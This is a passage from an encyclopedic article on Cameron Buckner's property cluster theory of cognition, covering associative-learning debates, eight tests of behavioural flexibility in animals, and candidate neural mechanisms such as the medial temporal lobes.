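# Cameron Buckner's property cluster theory of cognition and its use for machines

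## What the theory claims and the dispute it was built to settle

The property cluster theory of cognition is an account of what separates cognition from simpler psychological processes such as reflexes and conditioning. The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed it in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, a paper that appeared online in 2013 and in print in 2015. Buckner argues that cognition is a natural kind of process, which researchers can recognise by eight forms of flexibility, such as sensitivity to context, quick learning on new problems and the ability to drop a habit that no longer works. A process can lack some of the eight and still be cognitive, but showing only one or two in isolation is not enough. Some shared mechanism must also make them occur together.

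The theory classifies individual processes rather than whole creatures, so the same rat may use cognition to find its way through a maze but not to avoid a food that once made it ill. Buckner took the eight properties from comparative psychology, the study of how the minds of different species work, because its researchers repeatedly have to decide whether cognition or something simpler produced an animal's behavior. He mentions artificial agents only in a few closing remarks.

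Cognitive scientists have at various times defined cognition in terms of rules and representations, flexible behaviour, skilful coping and generally intelligent behaviour. Buckner complains that each new school's definition was vaguer than the last. When researchers now argue over whether emotion or perception is cognitive, it is unclear whether they disagree about the facts or only about what "cognitive" means.

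### A cluster instead of a mark

Buckner thinks the obvious solution, finding a simple mark of the cognitive, is hopeless. Such a mark would be a set of conditions that every cognitive process meets and nothing else does. Psychologists apply the word "cognitive" to map-like knowledge of space, memory for particular events, counting, imitation, language and much else. These resemble one another in various ways, but there is no single feature they all share.

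A sceptic can take that point further and argue that scientists should drop the word "cognition". On this view, psychologists grouped a dozen unrelated capacities together only because behaviourism, which explained behaviour without appeal to inner states, could predict none of them around 1970. Now that behaviourism has lost its influence, scientists could study each capacity separately. Buckner replies that even without a single shared mark, a cluster of marks could unite the capacities, provided something holds the cluster together.

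That proviso comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd. A natural kind is a category whose members have enough in common that findings about some are good evidence about the others. Uranium and earthquakes are natural kinds, but the things now in the boot of someone's car are not. Boyd's account of what makes a category a natural kind is called the homeostatic property cluster account. As Buckner states it, a natural kind is the largest class of items in which a significant number of scientifically interesting properties occur together because of at least one shared causal mechanism. No single property is essential. The account also implies that a real kind has more regularities than anyone has yet found, so Buckner treats the list of eight as provisional.

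Buckner's model case is metals. They conduct heat and electricity well, and at room temperature they tend to be solid, opaque, shiny, dense and ductile. Chemists studied them as a group long before anyone knew why these properties go together. They go together because the outer electron shells of metallic elements are only partly full. At room temperature the atoms form a lattice in which the outer energy bands of neighbouring atoms overlap, and electrons can flow freely through it. Gold and lithium have very different nuclei, but they share this arrangement. The outer electron structure varies from one metal to the next, which explains why some metals conduct better than others and why mercury is a liquid. Mercury is still a metal, and chemists learn something from how it differs from the others. Buckner wants "cognition" to name a broad kind with narrower kinds under it, as "metal" does.

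### The explanation to beat

Comparative psychologists have long favored explanations based on associative learning, in which an animal strengthens or weakens links between stimuli, responses and outcomes that occur close together. Buckner calls their method "Standard Practice" and identifies three habits in it. Researchers prefer an associative explanation whenever a plausible one exists. They expect anyone who proposes a cognitive explanation to have ruled out the associative ones. They also assume that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other, since otherwise an experiment to tell them apart would make no sense.

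The preference goes back to the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule that an animal should not be credited with a higher faculty if a lower one will explain what it did. Defenders of the rule usually appeal to simplicity. Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, prefers to argue from how common the processes are. Sea slugs and fruit flies show basic conditioning, and researchers have even reported it in the spinal cords of rats after cutting the connection to the brain. Unlike cognition, association is therefore always a plausible explanation of an animal's behavior.

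The trouble is that associative models have become very good. In the 2011 paper Buckner sets out the threat as a short argument:

1. Cognitive and associative explanations exclude each other.
2. Associative models will very probably explain all behaviour in the end.
3. If cognition explains no behaviour, it does not exist, because it has no other work to do.
4. So cognition very probably does not exist.

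Buckner replies that "associative" changes its meaning between the first two lines. In the first it describes a process inside an animal, and in the second a model that a scientist has built out of nodes and links. An associative model may depict a cognitive process, just as a black-and-white photograph may depict a colorful subject. This blocks the argument, but psychologists still face the harder problem of telling which associative models depict cognition and which replace a cognitive explanation.

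### Backward blocking, step by step

Backward blocking shows how hard that is. In the experiment, an animal first meets two cues together, say a light (A) and a tone (B), followed by a reward (written AB+). It then meets the light alone, again followed by the reward (A+). Finally, the experimenter presents the tone alone and measures the response. If the response to B has dropped, even though B has not appeared since the first phase, the animal has shown backward blocking. On the cognitive reading, the animal has worked out that A was the real cause of the reward.

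People do something similar. *Perceptual learning mechanisms with single-stimulus exposure* describes an experiment by Chapman in which participants saw two pairs of cues, AB and CD, each followed by the outcome. They then saw A with the outcome and C without it. Afterwards they rated B as a poorer predictor than D, though B and D had identical histories.

The classic associative model, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, cannot produce this. On each trial it changes a cue's strength by k(λ − ΣV), where k is a learning rate, λ is the strength that the reward can support and ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present. If λ is 1 and A and B are equally noticeable, the AB+ trials bring each cue to about 0.5, at which point the pair predicts the reward fully. The A+ trials then raise A to 1. B stays at 0.5 because the model changes only cues that are present, as *Forward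 and backward blocking in statistical learning* explains. Later theorists changed the model to fix this. Van Hamme and Wasserman, for instance, let it adjust an absent cue when a cue associated with it appears.

Defenders of cognition then turned to a higher-order version. The animal gets AX+, then XB+, then B alone without a reward (B−), and the experimenter tests A. Someone reasoning about causes would infer that B does nothing by itself, so X must have produced the reward when X and B came together. They would then conclude that X was also enough to produce it when A and X came together, and that A probably did nothing. Responding to A should therefore drop. A and B never appeared on the same trial, so a direct link between them cannot explain the drop.

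In 2001, James Denniston and colleagues built a model that gets the same result from associations, the Extended Comparator Hypothesis. It extends comparator theory, which puts the decisive step at the moment of testing. According to *Selectivity in associative learning*, the animal retrieves the link between the tested cue and the outcome and compares it with the link between that cue's companion in training and the outcome. In ordinary backward blocking, the A+ trials have strengthened A's link, so B's link is weak by comparison even though it has not changed. The extended model adds another round of comparison, in which the companion is itself compared with other cues. When the experimenter tests A, the relevant companion is X, and how much X counts against A depends on how X compares with B. The B− trials have weakened B's link to the reward, so X counts more against A, and A's link is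 weaker by comparison.

Some animal evidence fits this pattern. Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003) studied overshadowing, in which one cue in a pair reduces responding to the other. They found that an overshadowed cue blocked a new cue only after they had repeatedly presented the overshadowing cue without the outcome. Other results fit the model less well. In an experiment in *The fate of redundant cues*, the researchers presented one familiar cue without food and another with food. Comparator theory predicted changes in responding to the cues previously paired with them, but the researchers found no significant change. They allow that 56 trials without food may have been too few, and that a cue already paired with food may resist this kind of revaluation.

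So the model can reproduce a supposed hallmark of causal reasoning, whether or not animals use it. The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, whom Buckner discusses, saw both associative and cognitive features in the model. Like associative models, it relies on closeness in space and time, but it also posits structured processing at the moment of action, which associationists have traditionally avoided. Penn, Povinelli and others began to doubt the distinction between association and cognition.

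### Why neither tests nor models will do alone

Buckner would not settle the matter by counting any system that passes behavioural tests as cognitive, because he thinks it matters how the system passes. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rulebook, without understanding any of them. Like Ned Block, Buckner draws a moderate lesson from such cases, that a system's inner workings bear on whether its behaviour is intelligent.

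Researchers also lose sight of what a test was designed to do. A psychologist designs one to decide between two particular models, one associative and one cognitive. Later someone modifies the associative model so that it passes, and others conclude that the capacity was never cognitive or that the distinction between association and cognition is worthless, even though the test could only tell the two original models apart. Buckner gives the extended comparator model as an example.

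Defining cognition by style of model, with rules and propositions on one side and links and nodes on the other, fails for a different reason. Each format is powerful enough to express models usually written in the other. Programmers have written the Rescorla–Wagner model, the textbook associative model, as rules and symbols in the language Prolog, and neural networks can in principle implement theorem provers. The choice of format may therefore reflect the modeller's habits more than anything about the animal.

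Buckner therefore uses behaviour and models to correct each other. Scientists start by collecting the behaviours they want to explain as cognition. They work out a minimal list of capacities that would produce those behaviours, and check whether animals that have one of the capacities tend to have the others. If so, they look for a mechanism that would produce all the capacities and explain why they go together. If the mechanism shows that one of the capacities has a separate cause, they remove it and use the shorter list to improve their search for the mechanism. Cognition is whatever this process would settle on in the long run. A few counterexamples do not refute the theory, because revising the list is part of the method.

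Reproducing backward blocking is therefore not enough to make the comparator model a deflationary explanation, one that replaces cognition with something simpler. One also has to ask whether a mechanism that works as the model describes would produce the other forms of flexibility. Buckner thinks it would, since the model depends on relations between stimuli and not just on the strength of each one, and so counts the model as a partial sketch of a cognitive process. Buckner argues this quickly, pointing to the higher-order comparisons without going through the other properties one by one. In the 2011 paper, Buckner was more guarded, also allowing that a model modified to pass a test might correspond to no real process. Given the mixed conditioning results, that possibility is still open.

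### Should anyone be looking for a criterion?

Experts disagree about whether plants and microbes have cognition, and whether it can extend beyond the nervous system. *Rethinking the problem of cognition* (Akagi 2017) argues that most proposed criteria settle such questions by favouring one camp, and so mix what the science has established with guesses about where it will go. Akagi would prefer an account that represents the disagreement by showing which cases are agreed to be cognitive, which are agreed not to be, and which are disputed. Akagi treats Buckner as a partial exception because he offers the cluster as evidence of an underlying mechanism, not as a strict definition. But Buckner's theory still takes a side by classing learned taste aversion as non-cognitive, which Akagi finds hard to accept if "cognition" means everything that cognitive scientists study.

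Facchin (2023), in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that cognitive science is too divided to yield a single kind. Classical cognitive scientists hold that cognition is computation. Enactivists, who ground it in the activity of living organisms, deny this. Evidence will not easily settle the disagreement, because the camps also dispute what counts as evidence about cognition. Facchin grants that Buckner's account escapes many of these problems. But it leaves a "gray area" of uncertain cases, so it cannot serve the purposes for which people wanted a mark of the cognitive, such as fixing which disciplines belong to cognitive science. Facchin suggests treating Buckner's account as a separate project.

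Buckner concedes much of this in advance. The 2015 paper does not present its notion of cognition as the only defensible one, and Buckner calls the idea that it should govern every existing debate "probably false". The paper applies the notion to one dispute in one field and accepts that there will be borderline cases. This is a good reply to Facchin, who wants something Buckner never offered. It also greatly weakens Akagi's complaint, since a theory drawn from tests on animals need not cover every sense in which scientists use the word "cognition".

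Narrowing the theory to one field does not remove the complaint that it takes sides, because comparative psychologists and learning theorists disagree among themselves. Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argued in 2009 that even the simplest conditioning is better understood as reasoning with propositions, and anyone who accepts that will reject Buckner's verdict on taste aversion. Akagi allows that taking sides can be useful, and Buckner's theory could at least be shown to be wrong, since the properties in its cluster might turn out not to share a cause.

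The tolerance for borderline cases depends on the same point. Mercury is an unusual metal, but chemists confidently classify it as one because they understand how its electrons behave. Until psychologists can explain cognition in a comparable way, calling a case borderline only means that they do not know how to classify it.

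## How to test a behaviour for the eight properties

Buckner drew the eight properties from experiments that nearly all test for flexible behaviour. He considers flexibility alone too vague a standard, since random behaviour is also flexible in a sense. The eight properties are specific ways an animal can fit its behaviour efficiently to its surroundings.

Each test needs a specific rival explanation, which here is that the animal is a simple associative learner. Such a learner gives each stimulus a strength based on how often reward has followed it, and responds to a new stimulus only to the extent that it resembles an old one. More elaborate associative models, such as the comparator model, can do more, so showing that an animal outperforms the simple learner does not rule out every associative explanation.

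### Context-sensitivity

A context-sensitive process lets an animal respond differently to the same cue in different circumstances, whereas the simple learner would respond the same way everywhere. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys through hidden loudspeakers. On hearing an eagle call, monkeys in the treetops ran out of the tree, while monkeys in the bushes moved deeper into cover. The monkeys also came to ignore an individual that kept giving unreliable calls, even when it gave a different-sounding call with the same apparent meaning. The simple learner might respond as the monkeys did to the eagle calls by treating each combination of call and place as a separate cue, but that would not explain why the monkeys also ignored the unreliable individual's different-sounding call.

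### Speed

Psychologists also treat quick learning on new problems as a sign of cognition, because trial and error tends to be slow. The classic evidence is Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment on "learning sets". In each problem, a monkey saw two objects and could move one to look for food underneath. The food was always under the same object until Harlow brought out a new pair.

On the first trial of a problem the monkey can only guess, so the second trial is the earliest that can show learning. According to Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, Harlow's monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems, barely better than chance. Harlow gave them 344 problems, and on the last 112 they were right on more than 90% of second trials. By then they usually needed only one trial to learn which object to choose.

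The simple learner would not improve in this way, because it would have to start again with each pair. A feature that went with food in one problem might go with no food in the next. The monkeys were not just getting used to the apparatus either, since monkeys in these experiments typically get plenty of practice at moving objects for food beforehand.

Many psychologists once considered learning sets the strongest evidence of cognition in animals, but Medin doubted that they required anything so sophisticated. He rejected the idea that reward automatically strengthens a choice, because in some studies a reward had made monkeys less likely to choose the same object again. But he thought that expecting a reward might give a monkey feedback, and that this feedback would be similar from one problem to the next even when the objects were new. The monkey could then apply what it had learned to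 new problems through ordinary generalisation. If he is right, Harlow's result still counts against the simple learner, but it does not show that the monkeys grasped an abstract rule.

### Class formation

Class formation is the ability to sort things into categories with a firm boundary between members and non-members. The simple learner has no such boundary, so if it learns to peck at one shape, it will peck less at other shapes the more they differ from the first. An animal with a real category should respond about equally to all the members and much less to anything outside. Psychologists call this second pattern a rectangular generalisation gradient because it looks like a rectangle on a graph, whereas the simple learner's responses form a slope.

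The psychologist Shigeru Watanabe looked for this pattern in pigeons. He trained some birds to tell a single triangle from three randomly placed lines. When he tested them with other figures, their responses declined gradually as the figures became less similar to the original. Birds trained with many triangles responded strongly to new ones, and their responses dropped sharply at the edge of the category. Buckner takes this drop as evidence that these birds had learned a concept. It is stronger evidence than their even responses to new triangles, because a bird that has seen many triangles will find most new ones similar to at least one of them.

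An earlier experiment, reported in Watanabe's (1988) *Failure of visual prototype learning in the pigeon*, gives a reason for caution. It used triangles made of six dots. Four pigeons learned to tell a perfect triangle from random dots, and another four learned to do the same with distorted triangles. A computer made each distorted triangle by moving every dot two pixels in a random direction, which allowed 4,096 versions. Each bird trained until more than 90% of its pecks went to the correct kind of pattern, which took 18 to 93 daily sessions.

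Watanabe then showed both groups triangles with six levels of distortion, from none to five pixels. The birds trained on the perfect triangle responded less as the distortion grew. The birds trained on distorted triangles responded most to triangles about as distorted as the ones they knew, and less to the perfect triangle. If they had formed a firm category of triangles, they should have treated the perfect one as a full member. They had seen many different examples, so varied training does not always produce a category, though it may have done so with the line drawings.

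### Higher-order and abstract learning

Some tasks depend on a relation between stimuli, such as sameness, rather than on the features of any one stimulus. David Premack and colleagues gave a chimpanzee called Sarah analogy problems of this kind. In one, a banana was paired with a banana peel, and Sarah had to decide whether to pair an orange with orange peel or with a peeled orange. She did well, and also succeeded at judging whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation.

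The choice of task matters. In a matching task, the animal sees a sample and picks the option that matches it. Blaisdell and Cook (2005) report Premack's objection that an animal could succeed by picking whatever looks most similar. Premack preferred a same/different task, in which the animal gives one response when all the items are identical and another when at least one differs. Robert Cook and colleagues trained pigeons on this task with arrays of six icons, and the birds still succeeded when every icon was new. The simple learner would have had to guess, because it had learned only about the old icons.

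### Multi-modality

A multi-modal process combines information from different senses. Philosophers and psychologists have often taken this as a sign of central processing in a common code, rather than processing that works with only one type of cue.

Leanne Proops, Karen McComb and David Reby tested whether horses connect what they see with what they hear. They had a familiar horse led past the subject and out of sight, then played a call from a loudspeaker in the direction it had gone. The call came either from the horse that had just passed or from a different one. Buckner reports that the subjects looked sooner, longer and more often when the voice did not match the horse they had seen. A learner that did not connect sights with sounds would have had no reason to treat the two calls differently.

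The experiment is good evidence that horses connect what they see with what they hear. It is weaker evidence against association in general, because a horse that has often seen and heard a companion at the same time could have linked the companion's appearance directly to its voice. Looking behaviour is also hard to interpret. In later experiments, horses heard a human voice while two videos played side by side. They looked longer at the matching video when the videos showed a man and a woman, but longer at the mismatched one when they showed an adult and a child. Researchers took both results as evidence that horses match voices to faces. Unless researchers predict the direction in advance, they can count a difference either way as a success.

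### Inhibition

Inhibition is the ability to stop or reverse a behaviour when it no longer works. In a reversal test, experimenters train an animal to choose one of two options, then reward the other instead. A simple learner will eventually switch, but only after the old option has lost enough strength and the new one has gained enough, so the important result is how quickly the animal switches.

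Celia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a more demanding test for a cat that walks to its bowl at feeding time. The bowl would move away whenever the cat approached and come closer whenever the cat retreated. If the cat walks to the bowl because it wants food and believes that walking there will get it food, it should learn to back away. If walking to the bowl is a hardwired response, the cat will keep walking towards it. They also suggested testing the desire separately, by checking whether the cat goes to the bowl less when it is full.

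### Monotonic integration

A monotonic dimension is one along which an animal can order things, such as size, distance or social rank. Monotonic integration means combining what the animal has learned on separate occasions into such an order. An animal that finds a new route through a maze when its usual path is blocked may be doing this with places and landmarks.

The best-known test is transitive inference with five items, A to E. The experimenter trains an animal on four pairs, always rewarding the choice of the earlier item. Psychologists write these pairs as A+B−, B+C−, C+D− and D+E−, where + marks the rewarded item. With ten trials on each pair, the totals are as follows.

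| Item | Trials on which it was the rewarded choice | Trials on which it was the unrewarded choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 10 |

The animal then chooses between B and D, which it has never seen together. Each had been the right choice ten times and the wrong choice ten times, so a learner that went by these totals would pick each about half the time. An animal that has put the items in order should prefer B.

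Pairs that include A or E cannot show this. The animal was always rewarded for choosing A and never for choosing E, so the simple learner would also prefer A to any other item and any other item to E. For the same reason, the series needs at least five items. With four, the only pair without an end item is B and C, which the animal has already learned about in training.

The calculation assumes that the animal learns equally from every trial. In practice, an animal receives a reward only if it picks the right item, so its reward history depends on its choices and may not be perfectly balanced. Some associative models can also produce a preference for B, including one that Michael Frank and colleagues published in 2003.

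The symbolic distance effect is a subtler sign that an animal has put the items in order. Animals that show it choose faster and more accurately when two items are far apart in the series than when they are close together. An animal that worked through the series one pair at a time should be slower with distant items, because it would need more steps. The effect therefore suggests that the animal represents the whole order at once, perhaps as something like a line. Researchers have found it in humans, several other primates and corvids, the family of birds that includes crows and rooks.

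Buckner illustrates the effect by comparing A and E with B and D. This comparison is flawed because the simple learner would also find A and E easier, for the reason just given. With a series of six items, the experimenter can instead compare B and E, which are three places apart, with B and D, which are two places apart. This avoids the problem because all three items have the same balance of rewarded and unrewarded trials.

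### Expectation generation and monitoring

The last property is the ability to form expectations about complex regularities and notice when something violates them. Psychologists usually test for it by measuring how long an animal looks at events, assuming that it looks longer at surprising ones. They give no reward for looking, so the simple learner cannot use rewards to learn what is physically possible.

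Bird and Emery (2009), in *Rooks perceive support relations similar to six-month-old babies*, tested whether seven adult rooks recognise that objects need support. Because a bird's gaze is hard to track, they used the rooks' habit of peering through small holes. Each rook looked through a two-centimetre hole at a screen half a metre behind it. Each picture stayed on the screen for 60 seconds after the rook's first look, and the researchers timed every look from video without knowing which picture the bird was seeing.

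They ran four experiments, each with two possible and two impossible pictures:

- In the first, a small plastic container either rested on a wooden platform or floated in the air near it.
- In the second, the container always touched the platform, but in the impossible pictures it touched only the side.
- In the third, the platform supported either more than two thirds of the container's base or less than one third.
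- The fourth repeated the first with a cork and a metal platform, which the birds had never seen.

The rooks spent more total time looking at the impossible pictures in all four experiments, with the weakest evidence in the first (p = 0.046) and the strongest in the third (p < 0.001). Buckner writes that the birds also looked more often at the impossible pictures, but Bird and Emery found this only in the third experiment.

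The fourth experiment matters because it used objects the rooks had never seen. They had often seen the plastic container on a wooden platform, so they might have been bored by the possible pictures of it, but that can't explain their response to the new objects. However, a floating cork is also in an unusual position, and Bird and Emery accept that the birds may have looked longer because the position was new to them, whether or not they understood support.

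*The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* (Davidson, Miller and colleagues, 2017), a later study of a related bird, adds to the doubt. The researchers showed young jays pictures of cheese with and without support from a box. At three months, the 15 birds did not look longer at the impossible pictures than at the possible ones. At six months, the researchers added a piece of string to the pictures, either above the cheese, where it could have held it up, or below, where it could not. The eight birds with no experience of objects hanging from string looked longer when the cheese had too little support or none and the string was below, as one would expect if they understood support.

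The other seven had grown up with fruit hanging from string, and they looked longer at cheese with no box beneath it when the string was above. Birds surprised by an impossible event would have done the opposite. The researchers had put worms on the hanging fruit to help these birds overcome their fear of string, and suspect that the birds expected food. The jays were young and the pictures were different, so this is not a failed replication of the rook experiment. But it does show that an animal can look longer at something because of past rewards.

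### From test results to a verdict

Buckner's rule is that a cognitive process needs more than one or two of the properties but not all of them, and in applying it he expects a property only where the task gives the animal a chance to show it. A pigeon sorting pictures into two groups has nothing to put in order, so its failure to show monotonic integration is no evidence against cognition. Properties that nobody has tested should not count against cognition either, and anyone scoring a behaviour should record them separately from failed tests.

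Conditioned taste aversion shows how a behaviour can be learned quickly but fail other tests of flexibility. An animal that becomes ill after eating an unfamiliar food may avoid its taste from then on, sometimes after a single experience. But Buckner points out that this quick learning appears to work only for a narrow range of cues, mainly tastes and nausea, whereas Harlow's monkeys could learn quickly about any pair of objects they were given. The aversion also seems hard to suppress quickly when circumstances change.

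One ability can help an animal pass several tests, which complicates counting the properties. Medin describes chimpanzees that had repeatedly practised reversing a single problem. When they moved on to learning-set problems with new objects, they immediately did well on the second trial. They seemed to have learned to stay with a choice that was rewarded and abandon one that was not. That single rule would earn them credit for both speed and inhibition.

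Buckner does not specify how many properties a process must have, how well an animal must do on each test, or whether some properties matter more than others. Suppose a process is quick, sensitive to context and easy to reverse, but fails tests of class formation and abstract learning, and nobody has tested the other three properties. One researcher could call it cognitive because it passed three of the five tests, while another could decline to because it has shown only three of the eight properties. The scoring rules would not resolve their disagreement, even if they agreed about the result of every experiment.

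The lack of a fixed number of properties is a problem for anyone who needs a yes or no, but setting one would not help much. Any cut-off would be arbitrary. A cut-off of five, for example, would count a process with five unrelated abilities as cognitive and exclude one whose four abilities all had the same source. On Buckner's theory the second process is the stronger candidate, because cognitive processes are united by a shared cause. The test results can only suggest where to look for that cause.

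## Showing that the properties share a cause, and judging disputed animals

Most research groups specialise in one or two of the tests, so few have checked whether animals that show one of the eight properties also show the others. A sceptic can therefore still argue that psychologists lumped together unrelated abilities. Putting items in order and sorting pictures into categories, for example, seem to need different kinds of processing, and the species that can do these things have different brains and face different problems in the wild.

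To answer the sceptic, Buckner needs evidence that the properties occur together and a mechanism that explains why. Without the mechanism, a correlation might be a coincidence or a product of how researchers defined their measures.

### Do the properties occur together?

The main evidence in the 2015 paper comes from *Brains, Lifestyles and Cognition* (Lefebvre and Sol, 2008), a review of research on birds and mammals. Much of this research counts field reports, such as how often observers have seen a group of birds use tools or find food in a new way. Groups of birds that innovate more also use more tools and do better at reversal learning. Across primate species, innovation, tool use and social learning are positively correlated. Buckner notes that negative correlations appear to be rare. They should be common if these abilities were separate systems competing for the same resources, because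 an improvement in one would often come at the expense of another.

The review is less favourable than Buckner's summary of it. Buckner lists imitation among the abilities that correlate, but Lefebvre and Sol identify imitation in birds as the main exception. Pigeons and quail can imitate, but they have small brains and rank very low on innovation and tool use. The review also reports a negative relationship between storing food and innovation in the crow and tit families, though from a small sample. Buckner's eight properties do not include tool use, innovation or imitation. Buckner calls the overall evidence inconclusive but sees grounds for optimism.

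In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) later pooled 555 correlations between cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). A correlation of that size means that two measures share about 3% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. Poirier and colleagues consider this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

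Other researchers report what looks like stronger evidence. They give the same animals several tests and look for a single factor, a statistical summary of how far the scores rise and fall together. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports such a factor in pigeons, and *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (2024) extends the idea to insects. However, *A Modular Mind?* describes an earlier experiment in which one factor was not enough to account for chimpanzees' scores. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, the factors found in animals explain between 30% and 60% of the variation in performance.

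These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because weak correlations are enough to produce a factor at the low end of the reported range. Suppose a battery has k tests and every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. The first principal component, a common summary, then accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. With six tests and the average correlation of 0.185, this comes to 32%. Six uncorrelated tests would give 17%.

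The true correlations could be higher than the published ones, because unreliable tests lower the correlations that researchers measure. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) reviewed 143 papers and concluded that common tests of inhibition often lack validity and reliability. If half the variation in scores on every test were noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. But the published correlations could also be too high. *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, by Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues, warns that many studies of animal cognition use small samples and that researchers rarely report null results.

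Inhibition may not be a single ability. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* analyses five supposed tests of it in seven species, and the tests fall into two groups based on the scores. One group contains a test of waiting for a better reward and a test of looking for food in a new hiding place. The other contains three tests in which the animal must not reach straight for the food. The researchers think these three measure an understanding of physical causes. Seven species are too few to settle the matter, but Buckner might have to split inhibition into separate entries on his list.

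A strong common factor might also have nothing to do with cognition. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues, in *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, gave up to 187 pheasants simple colour discriminations to learn and then reverse. A single factor accounted for about 36% of the variation, even though associative learning can explain success on all of these tasks. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025), in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, describe genetic research on pheasants in which discrimination learning and inhibition had only a low genetic correlation, which suggests that these abilities are somewhat separate.

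Another mismatch between these studies and the theory is that Buckner claims the properties occur together in a process, whereas the studies compare animals. Even if every pigeon had a process with all eight properties, their scores might be uncorrelated if different things limited their performance on each test. Healthy or well-motivated pigeons might also do better on every test even if each test relied on a separate process. A more direct approach is to disable a suspected mechanism and see which abilities disappear together.

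### The medial temporal lobes

The first candidate for the shared mechanism is the medial temporal lobes, a region of the mammalian brain that contains the hippocampus. Buckner draws on the theory that animals have several memory systems. Procedural memory stores habits and motor skills, while declarative memory quickly stores more abstract knowledge that an animal can use flexibly. In Howard Eichenbaum and Neal Cohen's version of the theory, many parts of the brain can form simple associations, but the medial temporal lobes specialise in relations between stimuli, such as which came first or whether two are the same.

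A single mechanism for encoding relations could explain why the properties go together. An animal has to relate a cue to the cue's surroundings to be sensitive to context, and a sight to a sound to recognise a companion by its voice. To put items in order, it has to relate things it learned on different occasions.

Much of the evidence comes from animals with damage to the medial temporal lobes. In 1974, Hirsh suggested that a rat with a damaged hippocampus no longer uses cognition and merely responds to stimuli. According to Buckner, later lesion studies have linked the medial temporal lobes to context-sensitivity, inhibition, multi-modal integration and the learning of relations and orders. Other research connects them with the ability to form concepts. Buckner's list of lesion findings does not include speed or expectation monitoring. Lesions are also imperfect evidence of a shared cause,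 since damage to one region can destroy two neighbouring mechanisms, and the animal then loses two abilities with separate causes.

Another difficulty is that the patient known as H.M. could still do crosswords and chat with experimenters despite severe damage to his medial temporal lobes, although he struggled to acquire new cognitive skills. Buckner replies that the brain needs these lobes to form flexible representations but gradually transfers the representations to the cortex, a process called consolidation. On this view, the lobes help to set up cognitive processes but need not take part each time one runs.

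### A pattern of connections

Some neuroscientists doubt that each psychological ability has its own place in the brain. The traditional evidence for this is the double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs ability X but not Y, and damage to another impairs Y but not X. Critics object that a double dissociation shows where X and Y are located only if we already assume they are separate modules. Brain imaging suggests that most abilities use areas throughout the brain, and that each area contributes to many abilities.

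Buckner's second candidate is consistent with this. Cognitive processes might run on many different networks that share a pattern of connections. For example, these networks might spread more widely through the brain than the networks behind non-cognitive abilities and have more coordinating hubs. Buckner also cites a model in which neurons fired more synchronously when more connections formed chains, and less synchronously when more connections converged on the same neurons. Synchrony between distant areas might help a brain learn complex relations.

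However, such features vary by degree. One network can have slightly more hubs or chains than another, so there may be no boundary between cognitive and non-cognitive networks. Buckner responds that the models leave out constraints on real brains. Signals must travel far enough without interference from nearby networks, and evolution has to build on existing brains. Perhaps only networks that involve the medial temporal lobes can coordinate flexibly enough.

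That is still a guess about what brains can do. But gradual causes can have sudden effects, as when steadily cooling water freezes at a particular temperature. The important question is whether the eight properties emerge together as connectivity changes or appear one by one.

### What brain size shows

Buckner thinks measurements of brain size seem to favour the second candidate. According to the 2015 paper, hippocampal volume predicts only 11.5% of the variance in cognitive abilities, while ratios involving the entire cortex account for 99.5% in birds and 98.5% in humans.

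These figures come from Lefebvre (2010), *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild*, and show how well the size of the telencephalon, the large front division of the brain, predicts the sizes of its parts. After a correction for overall size, the telencephalon predicts 99.5% of the variance in the bird equivalent of the cortex, 98.5% in the primate cortex, and 11.5% in the primate hippocampus. Because none of the three figures measures cognition, Buckner's comparison supports neither candidate.

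The figures for behaviour are much lower. Lefebvre and Sol compared 22 groups of birds and found that measures of relative brain size explained between 35% and 38% of the variance in innovation and tool use, on average, while absolute brain size explained 1%. The size of the whole brain predicted these behaviours about as well as the size of particular areas. But since the size of those areas correlates closely with the size of the whole brain, size alone can hardly show which areas matter.

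Findings on the size of the hippocampus are a problem for the first candidate. Birds that store food tend to have a relatively large hippocampus, but in the small sample of crows and tits, storing food was associated with less innovation. Lefebvre treats the hippocampus as a specialised centre for spatial memory and attributes more general abilities to distributed networks.

Buckner suggests that better cognition may depend on better wiring rather than a larger hippocampus. That is plausible, but the same paper supports the first candidate with research on hippocampal volume and flexibility in the crow family. If hippocampal size is a poor guide to cognition when the results are unfavourable, it is also a poor guide in the crow research.

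### Combining the two proposals

Buckner thinks the two proposals may be compatible. He relies on Michael Anderson's idea that a brain circuit performs one basic operation, which can evolve to serve many uses. The hippocampus may have evolved to learn how places relate to one another. The same operation could then have helped animals learn sequences, and eventually remember events by where and when they happened. Consolidation would spread the resulting representations across the cortex, where brain imaging detects them.

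If this is right, networks that formed with help from the medial temporal lobes should have different connections from networks that formed without it, and the difference should affect behaviour. Buckner reports no test of this prediction.

### Birds, octopuses and bees

The theory classifies processes, so birds count as cognitive if some of their behaviour comes from a process of the right kind, and Buckner thinks it does. Birds and mammals inherited the hippocampus from a common ancestor, and even fish have a recognisable form of it. The pigeons that could tell whether new icons were the same or different are therefore good candidates for cognition.

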